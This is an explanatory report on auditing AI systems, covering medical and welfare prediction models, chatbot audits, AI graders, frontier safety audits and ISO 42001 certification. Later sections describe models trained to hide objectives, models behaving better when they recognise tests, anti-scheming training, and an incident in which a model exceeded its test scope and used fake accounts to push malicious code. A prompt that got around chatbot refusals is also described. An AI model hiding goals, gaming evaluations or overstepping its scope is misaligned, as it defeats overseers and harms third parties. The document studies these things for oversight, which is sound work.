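The child-welfare model that Eticas audited in Latin America shows how large this effect can be. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that the model predicts separation from the family, which happens to roughly 3 in 1,000 children, and suggests alerts for the 5% with the highest scores. Among 100,000 children, that means 5,000 alerts and about 300 separations. The model flags 73% of the children who are separated, or 219, so only about 4% of alerts concern a child whom the authorities later separate from the family.

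### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a model to warn hospital staff of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so random guessing would achieve 0.5.

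*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with whether patients developed sepsis in 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model's AUC was 0.63. At the alert threshold examined, it flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, of which 843 (12%) involved sepsis, and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%).

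The gap arose partly because Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria. One of the researchers said that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis" but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so the model could score well by detecting that suspicion.

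Some other hospitals got results like Michigan's, but not all did. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. Hospitals couldn't tell from Epic's figures where in that range their own results would fall.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital can adjust to its own past data. Epic reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. They ran the old version silently in the background to compare the two on the same patients. For each version and site, they set the threshold so the model caught 60%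 of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

| Range across four health systems | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of alarms that were right | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new version did better at every site, and this time the outside results were broadly in line with the developer's. Most alarms were still false. MetroHealth in Ohio had a higher AUC than Oregon Health & Science University (0.92 vs. 0.85), but a smaller share of its alarms were correct (20% vs. 26%) because sepsis was much rarer among its patients.

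These figures come from judging each patient's stay by the first score to cross the threshold. When the researchers instead counted every score and checked whether sepsis followed within four hours, only 2% to 4% of alarms were correct.

They also followed Epic's recommendation to ignore scores from the first hour if no blood count was available. This excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. At Michigan, where 30% were excluded, catching 60% of the remaining cases means catching only about 42% of all cases.

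Some hospitals did not switch to the second version despite the better evidence. In August 2025 Epic reported that 95 healthcare organisations, with 731 hospitals, used the second version. More than 100 organisations still used the first, four years after the Michigan study. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend that each hospital test the new model on its own patients, which would also show how many false alarms to expect.

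### Would it work the next time?

If an AI agent has a 90% success rate and each attempt succeeds or fails independently, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is 0.9 to the power of 8, or 43%. If the agent instead always fails at the same 10% of tasks and never at the others, a task that worked once will keep working, and users can learn which tasks to do themselves.

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tried to measure such differences separately from accuracy. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model made five attempts at each of the 26 sound airline tasks in τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that requires browsing the web and handling files. The researchers also reworded each instruction in five ways, changed the format of the data and made the agents' tools fail at random 20%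 of the time.

One way to measure consistency is to calculate (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of runs that succeeded, and average the results. A task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if half succeed. Suppose one agent always solves the same 80 of 100 tasks, and another solves each task 80% of the time. Both are 80% accurate, but over many runs the first has a consistency of 1 and the second 0.36.

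Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again, even though the researchers used settings that minimise randomness where the models allowed it. Most agents coped well when tools failed, but many coped less well when a request was reworded, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

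The study measured two properties of models' confidence, calibration and discrimination. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. But a model that reports 80% confidence in every answer can be perfectly calibrated without helping a user choose which answers to check. That requires discrimination, which means the model's confidence is higher when it is right than when it is wrong. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse.

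Agents can fail less often even when these scores improve slowly. An agent that always fails a task is perfectly consistent. If a later version succeeds in four runs out of five, its consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0.36, although most users would prefer the later version. The scores are therefore most informative when read alongside accuracy.

The study also covers a narrow range of work. Its finding that serious rule violations were rare comes from the 26 airline tasks. By the rule of three, even an agent that committed no violations on those tasks could commit one on about 11% of similar tasks. The researchers kept safety out of the overall score because averaging would hide the failures of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the remaining 1%.

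Updates can make any of these results out of date. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked two versions of GPT-4, released three months apart, whether numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. An early draft of the paper greatly exaggerated the drop, reporting a fall from 98% to 2%, because it used only prime numbers and the newer version answered "not prime" to almost everything.

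Auditors need more data to detect a change in error rate between versions than to measure the error rate of one version. If an update raises the error rate from 2% to 3%, an auditor needs about 3,800 outputs from each version for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Giving both versions the same questions can reduce that number, because differences in question difficulty cancel out.

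### Two audits of chatbot answers

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the consultancy Dewey Square Group to test seven chatbots and AI search tools. The researchers took questions from Google's most popular autocomplete suggestions and asked about 63 close races. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reported interim results from more than 150,000 answers. In a sample from October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote contained a factual error or old information. A smaller share, 5.9%, might have led someone astray, for example by causing them to miss a deadline.

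The distinction between these figures is useful because not every error does harm. Error rates on voting questions also varied by product. Anthropic's Claude was wrong or outdated in one answer in three, Microsoft's Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. An audit that scored only the answers would have missed a difference between languages in how often questions went unanswered. In Spanish, 32% of voting questions got a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

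Gardner's announcement doesn't give the number of graded answers for each chatbot. If Claude's one in three came from 30 answers, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 19% to 51%. With 300 answers, it would run from 28% to 39%.

NPR's McQue (2026) covered the tests nationally in November, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Anthropic objected that the researchers had done part of their work through an API, the interface that software developers use, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports the researchers' reply that they had compared Claude's API and web answers internally and found them similar.

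Developers have made this objection before. In 2024, Meta called an election test of its Llama 2 model "meaningless" because the testers had used an API, according to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*. The testers answered that voters may unknowingly use the same models through other companies' apps. An API test is fair evidence about those apps. An auditor making a claim about the public chatbot should test the chatbot itself or publish a comparison of its answers with the API's. The internal comparison makes Anthropic's objection less persuasive, but outsiders would need the paired answers to judge that comparison.

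NPR also ran its own test, which showed that wording can matter a lot. Five chatbots at first declined to recommend candidates to three invented voters. Telling the chatbots that the voter was "in a hurry" got around most refusals, and after two or three prompts all but Gemini gave some of the voters lists of candidates. OpenAI replied that the test deliberately sought a particular response and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. That is a good reason not to use the test to estimate how often voters get such lists, but it doesn't show that the refusals were robust.

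*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is a larger audit by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, working with the BBC and other members in 18 countries. Journalists from 22 organisations graded about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave, in 14 languages, to questions about the news. They graded the answers on accuracy, sourcing and other criteria.

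AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that 45% of the assistants' answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing was the most common fault, with serious problems in 31% of answers, and 20% had major inaccuracies. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than twice the rate of any other assistant, largely because of poor sourcing. The 45% includes sourcing problems as well as inaccuracies, so it does not mean that nearly half the answers were false, and it is not comparable with the 13.9% from the voting test, which counted only factual errors.

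The audit repeated a smaller BBC study from earlier in 2025, in which 51% of answers had significant problems. To compare the two fairly, the EBU and BBC used only the BBC's own results from each round, where the figure fell to 37%. The assistants have changed a great deal since then, so these percentages are now mainly useful as a baseline.

Journalists are well placed to check claims about their own reporting, but their employers compete with AI assistants for audiences. Journalists may also have noticed missing credits more than an ordinary reader would. Broadcasters could test whether these factors affected the grades by having people with no stake in the result regrade a random sample of the answers.

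### Can AI do the grading?

Expert judgement is usually the most expensive part of these audits, which gives auditors a reason to have a language model grade the answers instead. Rabanser and colleagues used a language model to find rule violations and list this as one of their study's limitations.

Early measurements of how often AI judges agree with people were encouraging. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4 with human experts at choosing the better of two chatbot answers. With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures fell to 66% and 63%.

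An AI grader that can choose the better of two answers may still fail to recognise a false one. On maths questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials, although it could solve the problems by itself. With a reference answer, it failed in only 3 of 20. AI graders are therefore more useful for checking outputs against known correct answers than for supplying those answers.

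OpenAI used this approach for *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025). Doctors wrote specific criteria for good answers to health questions, and GPT-4.1 judged whether each answer met them. Its verdicts matched doctors' verdicts about as well as individual doctors matched one another. However, OpenAI also used this grader to compare its own models with competitors', an arrangement that an independent auditor should avoid.

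AI graders have known biases. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. Some graders preferred an answer padded with repetition. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models tended to rate their own text above text that people considered equally good. Auditors can reduce these biases by presenting answers in both orders, asking about one specific claim at a time and using a grader from a different developer. Newer graders may have different biases, so auditors have to test the one they use.

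A grader from a different developer may still share the audited model's mistakes, and grading more outputs with AI doesn't correct for this. For example, if both models learned an old voter registration deadline from the same web page, the grader could mark the chatbot's wrong date as correct. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues found that on one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were especially similar, even across developers.

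Even without shared errors, a grader's raw count can be badly wrong. If a grader catches 90% of errors and passes 90% of correct answers, and 1% of answers are wrong, it will mark 10.8% as wrong. An auditor who knows the grader's own error rates can correct for this:

true error rate = (share marked wrong − false positive rate) / (1 − false positive rate − false negative rate)

In this example, the formula gives (0.108 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.1 − 0.1), or 1%. But if the auditor measured the grader's error rates on another chatbot, the grader might catch only half of this chatbot's errors because it makes the other half itself. It would then mark 10.4% of answers as wrong, and the formula would give 0.5%, half the true rate.

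Auditors can correct for an AI grader's errors by having experts grade a random sample of the same outputs without seeing the AI's verdicts. The auditors then use the differences between the two sets of grades to adjust the AI's error count. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) develops this method. Experts can also start with the answers the AI marked wrong, which helps them find errors quickly but doesn't show how many there are overall.

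How much expert time this saves depends on the grader's accuracy. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if the grader is no more accurate than the audited model, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of expert judgements needed by more than half. An auditor of one of the best models, for which no better grader exists, would still need at least 500 expert judgements to get the precision that 1,000 would give without an AI grader.

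## How are the safety claims of leading AI developers audited?

An auditor can estimate a chatbot's error rate by checking a sample of its answers. Sampling works badly for the main safety claims of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. A developer may claim that its model is very unlikely to help someone build a biological weapon, or to sabotage the company's own research. There may be no past cases of such harms to count, and a sample of ordinary outputs is very unlikely to contain one.

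Many of these claims also concern things that customers never see. Brundage and colleagues point out that a frontier developer runs many models, including research models and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. An auditor could correctly find that the public chatbot is well controlled but miss a riskier system that only employees use. A company might also protect its public service but leave its model weights exposed to theft.

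For such reasons, many evaluators no longer think it is enough to test a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could do serious damage inside the company long before the public can use it. The damage depends partly on whether the company monitors all its models and how staff respond to warnings. Apollo gives the example of a 2026 incident involving the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The incident arose too early in development for tests of the final version to catch it.

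In early 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, piloted assessments of whole companies with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The pilot, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, examined the risk of a "rogue deployment", in which AI agents inside a company operate without its knowledge or permission. In a June progress report, METR (2026) called periodic assessments of this kind much more promising for misalignment risks than assessing a single model at its release.

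### Four levels of assurance

Two audits of the same company can justify very different amounts of confidence, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), based on what the auditor sees and for how long.

| Level | What the auditor sees | Duration | Confidence in the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system, through an API, and a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months | No glaring problems in that system, if the company's statements are true |
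| AAL-2, moderate | Some of the internals of key systems, extensive internal documents, incident records and staff in several departments | At least several months | The company does what it claims in the areas sampled, if it is not actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high | The internals of all models, the training data, and any process or decision | Several years, with continuous monitoring | The conclusion is very likely true, unless the company is capable of very sophisticated deception |
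| AAL-4, very high | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Continuous | The conclusion holds even if a well-funded company tries to cheat |

If a developer secretly trained a second, more dangerous model, an AAL-1 auditor would not notice, because they test only the declared one. An AAL-2 auditor might read genuine records of the declared model's training and still miss the second model. An AAL-3 auditor compares the developer's total use of computing power with its declared projects, so a large secret training run would show up as unexplained use. The developer could falsify its records to hide this, which is why AAL-4 includes checks on the hardware itself.

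In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommended it as a minimum for all frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimated, "with very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. At the time, AAL-3 seemed very difficult at best and AAL-4 seemed infeasible. They suggested that AAL-4 might eventually be used to verify an agreement between the United States and China, where neither side would trust the other's claims.

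The levels make it harder for a company to present a three-week test as proof of safety. But an auditor who has full access and enough time may still lack skill and choose the wrong tests. Several people who wrote the paper also work for organisations that would carry out these audits.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, takes a narrower view. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) covers outside checks on dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them, and explicitly excludes broader auditing and regulatory compliance. The Forum describes three functions for outside assessors. They can check the developer's own work (confirmation) by repeating its tests, reviewing its methods or examining the reasoning that leads from results to a safety claim. They can test the claim with their own methods (robustness assessment). They can also lend the developer expertise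 or staff that it lacks (supplementation).

Repeating a test to confirm its result can expose a coding or scoring mistake, but a badly designed test will give the same misleading result again. Reviewing the methods can reveal the bad design, though the Forum notes that a review cannot catch errors in running the test.

The two proposals differ mainly on who decides what to examine. In the Forum's account, developers choose when to bring in assessors and how deep the assessment goes, based on what they consider most useful. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to set their own criteria and change the scope when they find something worrying, and to draw adverse conclusions if a company refuses access without good reason. The Forum's approach is adequate for a company that sincerely wants to find its mistakes, but it gives much less protection when a company would prefer not to find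 them.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (October 2025) judged the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models to be "very low, but not fully negligible". METR's independent review appeared at the same time. Later reports have followed a similar pattern, in which Anthropic makes an argument and METR assesses it.

The largest so far is Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026, which covers the models the company had in mid-July. One part concerns the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings, which Anthropic rated "low", up from "very low" in February. The argument has the form of a safety case, a set of claims, each backed by evidence, that together support a conclusion.

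Anthropic first argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which they would need to do serious harm unnoticed. It then considers three kinds of misalignment. It expects little harm from known problems, or from unknown ones that appear only in particular contexts. It thinks a severe unknown problem that affects a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely. Finally, it argues that safeguards such as monitoring would probably prevent a catastrophe from the first two kinds, and are "somewhat likely" to prevent one from the third.

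In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contains material omitted from the public version, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". In the Forum's terms, they examined the reasoning but did not repeat the tests. They therefore lacked the direct access to models that Brundage and colleagues expect even at AAL-1. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and METR reports that none of the review's conclusions changed while the company checked the text.

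METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples withheld from the public also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

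How much risk a reviewer can rule out depends on which parts of the safety argument they accept. Suppose a company estimates a 1 in 20 chance that its model is dangerously misaligned, a 1 in 50 chance that it is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and a 1 in 5 chance that the safeguards fail. If these are independent, the risk is 1 in 5,000. A reviewer who trusts only the capability estimate can conclude only that the risk is at most 1 in 50. The three may not be independent, since a more capable model would probably be better at hiding its misalignment and at getting past the safeguards.

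METR's agreement therefore gives some reassurance about the models of July 2026 but very little about their successors. If later models are more capable, METR's main reason for agreeing will weaken, and safety will depend more on the safeguards that METR doubted.

In May, METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR objected to the small sample and the way the questions were framed, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only seen the evidence in Anthropic's report. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model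 had automated any key field.

METR agreed with Anthropic in both cases, but a summary that said only this would omit most of what METR found. The May review also depended on events after release. Three months without problems is evidence about a model, but it comes too late to inform the decision to release it.

### Assessors inside the company

METR wrote its October review under an older arrangement. Five days before the review appeared, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. Assessors embedded in this way can follow a model through training and talk to the people who build it, instead of receiving a finished report. Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In mid-November, OpenAI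 announced its own agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six METR staff; others with less access | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access and scope | Internal tools and systems, much like Anthropic's own risk assessment team | Embedded access, within a scope agreed with each assessor |
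| Publication | METR publishes its risk assessments; Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently |
| Company's control over reports | Can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic gives one team broad access, while OpenAI divides the work among several. A team with broad access is more likely to notice a problem that nobody asked about. Several teams bring more kinds of expertise, and one can catch another's mistake, but a problem may lie outside all of their agreed scopes. METR works with both companies, which lets it compare them. Brundage and colleagues warn that companies that share an auditor may worry about their secrets reaching a competitor.

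Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have more limited rights to publish. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Outside pressure for such arrangements is growing. Anthropic and others pledged in a White House accord to use external auditors or evaluators, and Illinois has an audit mandate, but each company still largely sets the terms of its own arrangements.

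A developer's right to redact an audit report can matter almost as much as a right to veto it. On 5 November, METR published a high-access assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers advance faster.

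That is a legitimate reason, particularly for anyone who fears a race between developers. But readers have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence they cannot see, and METR reports that much of the redacted material could plausibly be read in more than one way. METR had the right to disclose that material was redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see how much is missing, which they could not have done if Anthropic had shortened the report without saying so.

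Even with the extra access, METR only partly agreed with Anthropic. In a companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic has compared embedded assessors to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks, but critics doubt that such assessors can restrain a company. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. The point about authority seems right, because a developer that dislikes a report can decline to renew the arrangement, while a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. Embedded assessors cannot order a company to fix a problem, but they can still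 tell the public about it, which might drive away customers or bring in a regulator.

### Finding an objective that researchers hid

Access is useful only if auditors know what to do with it. Researchers can test whether they do by building a model with a known problem and asking auditors who don't know about the problem to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*.

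Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, a program that scores the chatbot's answers so that the chatbot learns to give better ones. Marks and colleagues wrote documents describing 52 invented biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and trained a language model on these documents. They then trained it to exploit some of the biases, and it went on to exploit others that it had never been rewarded for exploiting. It had apparently acquired a general objective of getting high scores from reward models, and the researchers also trained it not to reveal this objective when asked.

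Four teams then had up to three days to look for worrying behaviour and explain its cause. Three could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model through an API, and it did not find the objective.

The successful teams searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing behavior from the model, and used sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into components that people can often interpret. If one of these components responds to text about reward models, for example, an auditor can look for training documents that activate it to learn what the model was taught.

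The experiment shows that an audit can uncover an objective that a model conceals, but it is weaker evidence that auditors need deep access to do so. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there was a 1 in 4 chance that it would be the team with only the API. The task was also easier than a real audit in one respect, because the training data contained documents about the biases the model exploited. A model that developed an unwanted objective by accident might have no such documents in its training data.

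Human teams are expensive, so researchers have also tried using AI agents. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) had an agent investigate the same model with similar tools. It found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, which rose to 42% when another agent combined the findings of many investigations.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test, with 56 models that were each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country, and not to confess to it. An AI investigator did best with tools that used other models to write varied questions for the model being tested. Tools for examining a model's internals sometimes helped, but some tools that worked well alone didn't make the investigator more successful, because it didn't always make good use of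 the evidence they produced. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had implanted the behaviour. Models trained on documents, like the one in the 2025 experiment, were easier to catch than models trained on examples of the behaviour.

A benchmark in which every model has a hidden objective cannot measure false alarms. If hidden objectives are rare, most of an agent's alarms could be false even if it seldom flags a sound model, as with the alarms for sepsis. Auditors can partly deal with this by requiring evidence that a person can check, such as a training document or a behaviour that anyone can reproduce. An agent that is often wrong may then still help people decide where to look. It would be a poor basis for declaring a model safe, because an agent that misses more than half of the hidden objectives will often find nothing in a model that has one.

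### When a model recognises a test

Most evidence about a model's safety comes from watching how it behaves in tests. Its main limit is that a model may behave differently if it recognises the test. Volkswagen had to program its cars to detect an emissions test, but a language model may learn to recognise tests from its training.

By 2025, models could often distinguish tests from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models a mixture of transcripts from tests and real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, distinguished them with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

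Models can behave differently when they recognise a test, which can make the results misleading. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But models also behaved better when they believed they were being tested, so the researchers could not rule out that this belief explained part of the improvement.

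A 2026 dispute shows why this makes results hard to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards Anthropic uses for its general-release models were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one case in which the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

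Anthropic and AISI both concluded that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they tested, and that newer models behaved better. They disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the newer models recognising that they were being tested. The test scores fit both explanations. Better training would make the newer models safer to use, but if they recognised the test instead, they may be no safer.

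Some arithmetic shows how much evidence an auditor can lose. By the rule of three, n independent tests without misbehaviour give an upper bound of about 3/n on its rate. But suppose the model recognises a share r of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only the remaining n(1 − r) tests are informative, so the bound becomes

upper bound ≈ 3 / [ n(1 − r) ]

With 3,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.1% if the model recognises none of them, 1% if it recognises 90%, and 10% if it recognises 99%. More tests of the same kind help only a little, and they don't help at all if the model recognises every test. The auditor rarely knows what share of the tests the model recognises. The formula may also be too optimistic, because the tests the model doesn't recognise may be the mildest ones.

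In its August risk report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Auditors can respond by building tests from real tasks, sampling what models do in ordinary use inside the company, and examining the model's internals, all of which require more than API access. Auditors have also relied on the reasoning that many models write out before they act. However, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, so this reasoning is becoming weaker evidence.

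### Can auditors keep pace?

One argument against relying on audits is that their findings can be out of date by the time they are published. Anthropic's August report described its models as of 15 July, and METR published its review of the misalignment section on 20 October, 97 days later. Even an AAL-2 audit takes at least several months, so the company may have replaced the model by the time the audit ends. Higher levels would keep auditors inside the company continuously, but Brundage and colleagues did not expect AAL-3 to be ready before 2027.

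A second difficulty is that tests become less informative as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. If a model solves nearly every task in a test, the result no longer shows whether it is slightly or far above the level the test was built to detect. New tests need harder tasks, and people may need days or weeks to establish how hard those are. This is a particular problem because METR agreed that the risk was low mainly on the grounds that capabilities were limited. An auditor who can no longer measure the upper limit of a model's capabilities can't rely on that reason, even if the model is harmless.

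Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors don't have to start over with every model. A company's rules for approving a release, its security and its safety culture change more slowly than its models, so auditors can examine these in depth from time to time. Automated checks can monitor the parts that change daily, and a major release or an incident can trigger a special review. An audit's conclusion would lapse once its stated conditions no longer held. Embedded assessors also save time because they can start work while a model is still in training.

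Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle at the largest companies. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for independent evaluation. Together that is $400 million a year, enough in principle for up to 400 AAL-2 audits at the estimated minimum price. Expertise is harder to buy, because few people can yet judge an argument like Anthropic's. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

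The reply is convincing about speed. Auditors who already work inside a company, using AI agents to help them search, can report on a new model much sooner than a team that first has to negotiate a contract. The reply is less convincing about the strength of the evidence, because earlier access doesn't give auditors a way to rule out a hidden objective or measure how often a model recognises a test. Where the evidence falls short, a developer could delay releasing a model until auditors can support the claim that it is safe, but neither Anthropic's arrangement nor OpenAI's gives assessors the power to require this.

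## Which standards and certificates exist, and what do they attest?

The assessors inside frontier developers work without an agreed standard, but companies that buy ordinary AI products can choose among vendors with a growing variety of certificates. Some standards set out how an organisation should manage its AI, others explain how to test a system, and a few govern the auditors. Buyers can easily confuse these types. A certificate for AI management, for example, confirms that a vendor has suitable procedures and follows them, but not that its hiring tool is accurate or fair.

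### Certifying how a company manages AI

The main international standard for AI management is ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in December 2023. An organisation that adopts it must set an AI policy, make people responsible for it, assess how its systems might affect others, and correct the problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, such as checking data quality and keeping logs while a system runs. The organisation decides which controls apply to it and must justify leaving any out.

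The certification audit has two stages, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. Auditors first review the documents and the design of the management system, then examine whether it works in practice. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit every year.

Suppose the hiring-tool vendor's procedures require a bias test before each release. The auditors might pick five releases, ask for the test results and check that a manager approved them. They would object if the vendor had skipped a test, but they would not normally repeat one. Under the standard, the vendor also decides how much bias should block a release. If the vendor sets its minimum impact ratio at 0.7, it can release a version with a ratio of 0.73 and still comply.

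ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, governs the bodies that issue these certificates. It adds AI-specific rules to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems. Certifiers' staff must have relevant technical knowledge, and a binding annex on audit time restricts how far certifiers can compete by cutting hours. ISO (2025) classifies this certification as third-party work, although the client chooses and pays the certifier.

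The general standard forbids companies to put a management system certification mark on a product, because buyers might think the product itself is certified. A mark for an AI product requires a separate scheme under ISO/IEC 17065, though that scheme can use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as part of its evidence.

Accreditation bodies check the certifiers. The American body ANAB granted its first accreditation for 42001 in September 2024, according to the audit firm Sensiba, ten months before 42006 came out. Early certificates may therefore rest on less consistent audits. A buyer should check who accredited the certifier and which of the vendor's products the certificate covers.

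### Guidance on bias and quality

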